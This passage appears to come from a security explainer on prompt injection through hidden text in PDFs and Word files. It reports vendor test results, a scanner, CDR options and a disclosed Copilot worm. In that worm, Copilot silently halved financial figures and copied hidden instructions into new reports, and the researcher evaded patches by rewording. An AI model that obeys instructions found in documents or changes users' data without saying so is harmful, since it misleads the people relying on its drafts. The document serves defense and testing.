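In March 2026, Liu and Ming tested PDFs through the official APIs of seven services. For each of their 25 gaps between the drawn page and the extracted text, they built documents whose extracted text contained a harmless false claim or a changed answer. They counted a gap as exposed if the service repeated the false text in at least one of ten calls.

That threshold is low, but the results were stable. In 161 of the 169 combinations of service, gap and task that ever produced a failure, the service failed at least eight of ten calls. No service produced the false text in 1,260 control runs, which used the same documents without the gap. Liu and Ming did not count answers that only warned about hidden text.

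Every service exposed gaps, from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. Eleven of the gaps, including white text on a white page, depend on hidden text, so a service that removed hidden text thoroughly would expose few or none of them. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 exposed all 11, Gemini 3 exposed ten, and Kimi K2.6 exposed seven.

The number could change when the same vendor's model read the file through a different product:

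| Model | Gaps exposed through the API | Gaps exposed in web chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

Kimi and Qwen each exposed 17 gaps through the API and three or four fewer in web chat, though Qwen's web chat ran a different model. Results can also change when another company hosts the model. GPT-5.4 exposed 17 gaps instead of 21 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, while Sonnet 4.6 exposed the same number through Amazon's. A security team that approves a model based on API tests therefore can't assume that staff who use the chat website have the same protection.

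Three Anthropic models of different sizes had the same 15 gaps when used through the API. They presumably share the software that processes PDFs, and the more capable models did not compensate for what it let through.

Gemini's web chat exposed no gaps in one-page PDFs, which is consistent with reading pictures of the pages. Liu and Ming then added harmless pages before the page with the false text. The chat still exposed no gaps at 40 or 80 pages, but at 120 pages it exposed 21 of the 25, more than Gemini's API did on single pages. It gave the user no sign of the change. Liu and Ming suspect that Google switches to text extraction for long files to save money, but they could observe only the answers.

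A buyer who tested Gemini's web chat with a short sample contract would therefore have seen perfect results but learned nothing about how it handles a 130-page master agreement. Protection for short PDFs also does not carry over to other formats. Gemini failed all of Li's trials with Office files seven months later.

Running a model on the buyer's own computers does not solve the problem either. Liu and Ming tested Ollama and LM Studio, two programs that run models locally, and could inspect the exact text that each gave to its model. That text differed from the page for 16 of the 25 gaps in Ollama and 17 in LM Studio. This is the most direct evidence in either study because it doesn't depend on how the model answered.

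Today's numbers may be lower, because newer models have replaced most of those tested in March and Liu and Ming reported their findings to all seven vendors. Liu and Ming have not treated the vendors' responses as confirmation of the problem. A buyer can check for changes by keeping a few test files and uploading them again every month. In a controlled comparison, Liu and Ming used a four-page file to distinguish all 16 of the PDF programs and pipelines they studied. With a commercial service, such a file can show that the service's behaviour has changed, but not exactly which software it uses.

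### Filters that remove some hidden text

Of those 16 programs and pipelines, only OpenDataLoader, an open-source tool that converts PDFs for AI systems, advertised built-in filters against planted instructions. It comes closer to disarming files than anything else in the study. Liu and Ming found that it removed text of almost no size, text squashed to zero height, and text in switched-off layers. It let through the other eight kinds of hidden text they tested, including white, fully transparent and covered text. It also returned the false text in three gaps that involve no hidden text, for 11 failures in total.

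Kimi's service largely suppressed standalone hidden paragraphs but usually let through short runs of hidden characters attached to visible text. In one test, the page showed a short review code, but the extracted text contained the same code with three extra characters. In the supplier's contract, a single hidden zero could turn a 3% limit on price increases into 30%. A filter that works on whole paragraphs would remove the hidden instruction to describe the contract as low risk but let that zero through.

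OpenAI may also have added some filtering. GPT-5.5 exposed 18 gaps, three fewer than GPT-5.4, because it no longer returned text off the page, text of almost no size, or text with no height. Azure's version of GPT-5.4 also stopped returning these three. Software can identify them from size and position alone, whereas it must check the background to identify white text, which GPT-5.5 still returned.

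Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that looks for all 25 gaps and takes under 0.3 seconds per PDF. It found hidden text in 0.48% of 5,000 PDFs from the web, and replacement text or altered character tables in 0.46%. These are rare enough that the flagged files can go to a slower check. The scanner also flagged all 25 test files, but this is a weak result because Liu and Ming designed each rule for the file it was tested on. The scanner only warns, so the buyer still needs another tool to rebuild the file.

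### How Copilot in Word kept the text and dropped the colour

On 28 July 2026, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack starts with instructions in white, eight-point text in a Word document. According to Måløy, Word strips the colour and font size before it sends the text to the model, a step that outside tests can only infer.

Disarming would do the opposite, using the colour to find and delete the words that a reader can't see. Word, like the plain-text conversion described earlier, kept the words but removed the evidence that anyone had hidden them. A minimum font size would not have helped much, since legitimate footnotes often use eight-point type.

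In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot drafted a report using the malicious document as a source. It halved every financial figure and copied the document's instructions into the new report in white text, without mentioning either change. When he started another session with only the new report attached, Copilot halved the figures in the next draft and copied the instructions again. In *AI Worming through Word*, Willison (2026) notes that hidden white text is familiar from job applications, but this was the first he had seen that was designed to copy itself.

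The attack spreads only when someone drafts or edits with Copilot while an infected file is among Copilot's sources. But the user doesn't have to choose that file. In one test, Copilot searched OneDrive for a quarterly report and used a malicious document it found outside the folder that held the other sources. According to The Hacker News, the disclosure reports no use of the technique by real attackers.

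A CDR tool at the email gateway could stop the first document by removing its white text, but it would not process the infected report, which an employee created inside the company. To catch such copies, the buyer would also have to clean files when the assistant reads them or check every file that the assistant writes.

Måløy reported the flaw to Microsoft on 6 March, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. In early April, a new version of the editing feature blocked his original wording. He got around it with different wording the same week, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. On 14 July, Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. The next day he repeated the attack on GPT-5.6, then the newest model available, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. The attack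 still worked on the day he published.

Måløy writes, in a passage quoted in jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026), that each fix blocked the specific prompts he had reported, so he then needed altered ones. But neither fix, as reported, changed the step in which Word keeps invisible text and discards its formatting.

Microsoft replied that it blocks malicious instructions "at multiple points" and that customers should be careful with unknown content and review what Copilot produces, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. Reviewing helps with the halved figures if the reviewer knows the right ones, but not with white text that the reviewer can't see. Microsoft had itself written in June that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary".

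Måløy thinks the problem has no easy fix, because a model has to read untrusted text to judge whether it is safe, and by then the text may already have influenced it. A second model that checks the first would have the same weakness. This is a strong argument against relying on models to recognise instructions in visible text as attacks, but it applies much less to the white text in his demonstration. Ordinary software can compare the colour of text with the colour of the page without interpreting the text, and Word has both colours before it strips them. Microsoft could delete or label invisible text at that point, which would end the concealment this attack depended on but would not stop visible instructions.

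The evidence for the flaw is good, since Microsoft confirmed it, but outsiders can't repeat the exact test because Måløy withheld his wording. The press reports don't include a success rate, so it isn't clear how often the attack worked. The Hacker News found no entry for the flaw in the public vulnerability databases and no separate Microsoft advisory. By contrast, Microsoft gave an official vulnerability number to Måløy's findings about Copilot in Outlook, and it fixed another flaw in Copilot's memory for all customers without their having to do anything, according to iTnews.

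TechRadar reported that a further fix was in the works. In October, Li tested Copilot's web interface with text formatted as hidden instead of white text, and Copilot repeated the hidden claim in all ten trials. The different interface and hiding method mean the tests are not a direct follow-up, but they show that at least one Microsoft product was still passing invisible text to its model more than two months after the disclosure.

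Until Microsoft changes this, a user can check a suspicious document by hand. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* suggests selecting all the text in a copy and setting the font colour to automatic, which turns white text black. Document Inspector can then look for text formatted as hidden, which changing the colour would not reveal. These checks are practical for one contract, but not for every file Copilot might find in OneDrive.

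### Do CDR vendors offer the missing step?

Most of these products let hidden text through, so a separate CDR tool in front of them could be useful. Vendors have noticed the opportunity, but the test results that OPSWAT cites, described earlier, don't show that its tool removes hidden text. Neither does Glasswall's promise of "fully functioning files", also described earlier, since a contract with white text in it still functions fully.

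The case against these tools is also partly untested, because Li did not run the five documents through any CDR product. A product with a rule for hidden text might stop two of them, but the three that use a number format, slide order and a footer would need a different defense.

An independent laboratory could settle much of this by adapting the two studies. It would put harmless false claims in each channel of a set of Office files and PDFs, rebuild the files with each CDR product's default settings, and give the rebuilt files to the same extractor and model. It would also need clean versions of the files to measure how much visible content each product removed. Some of the files should be long, given what happened to Gemini at 120 pages.

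Testing varied documents would be more useful than repeating a test on the same file. By a standard rule of thumb, a laboratory needs about 300 trials without a failure to be reasonably confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. But software that removes a hidden run of text once will usually remove an identical one every time, so testing 300 copies of one file would show little about how the software handles the next supplier's contract.

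In the meantime, a buyer can run the marker test described earlier on a CDR tool, because the tool returns a file the buyer can search, whereas a chat assistant returns only an answer. During a trial, the buyer should ask for the rebuilt versions of its own contracts, including the longest and most heavily edited, and compare them with the originals.
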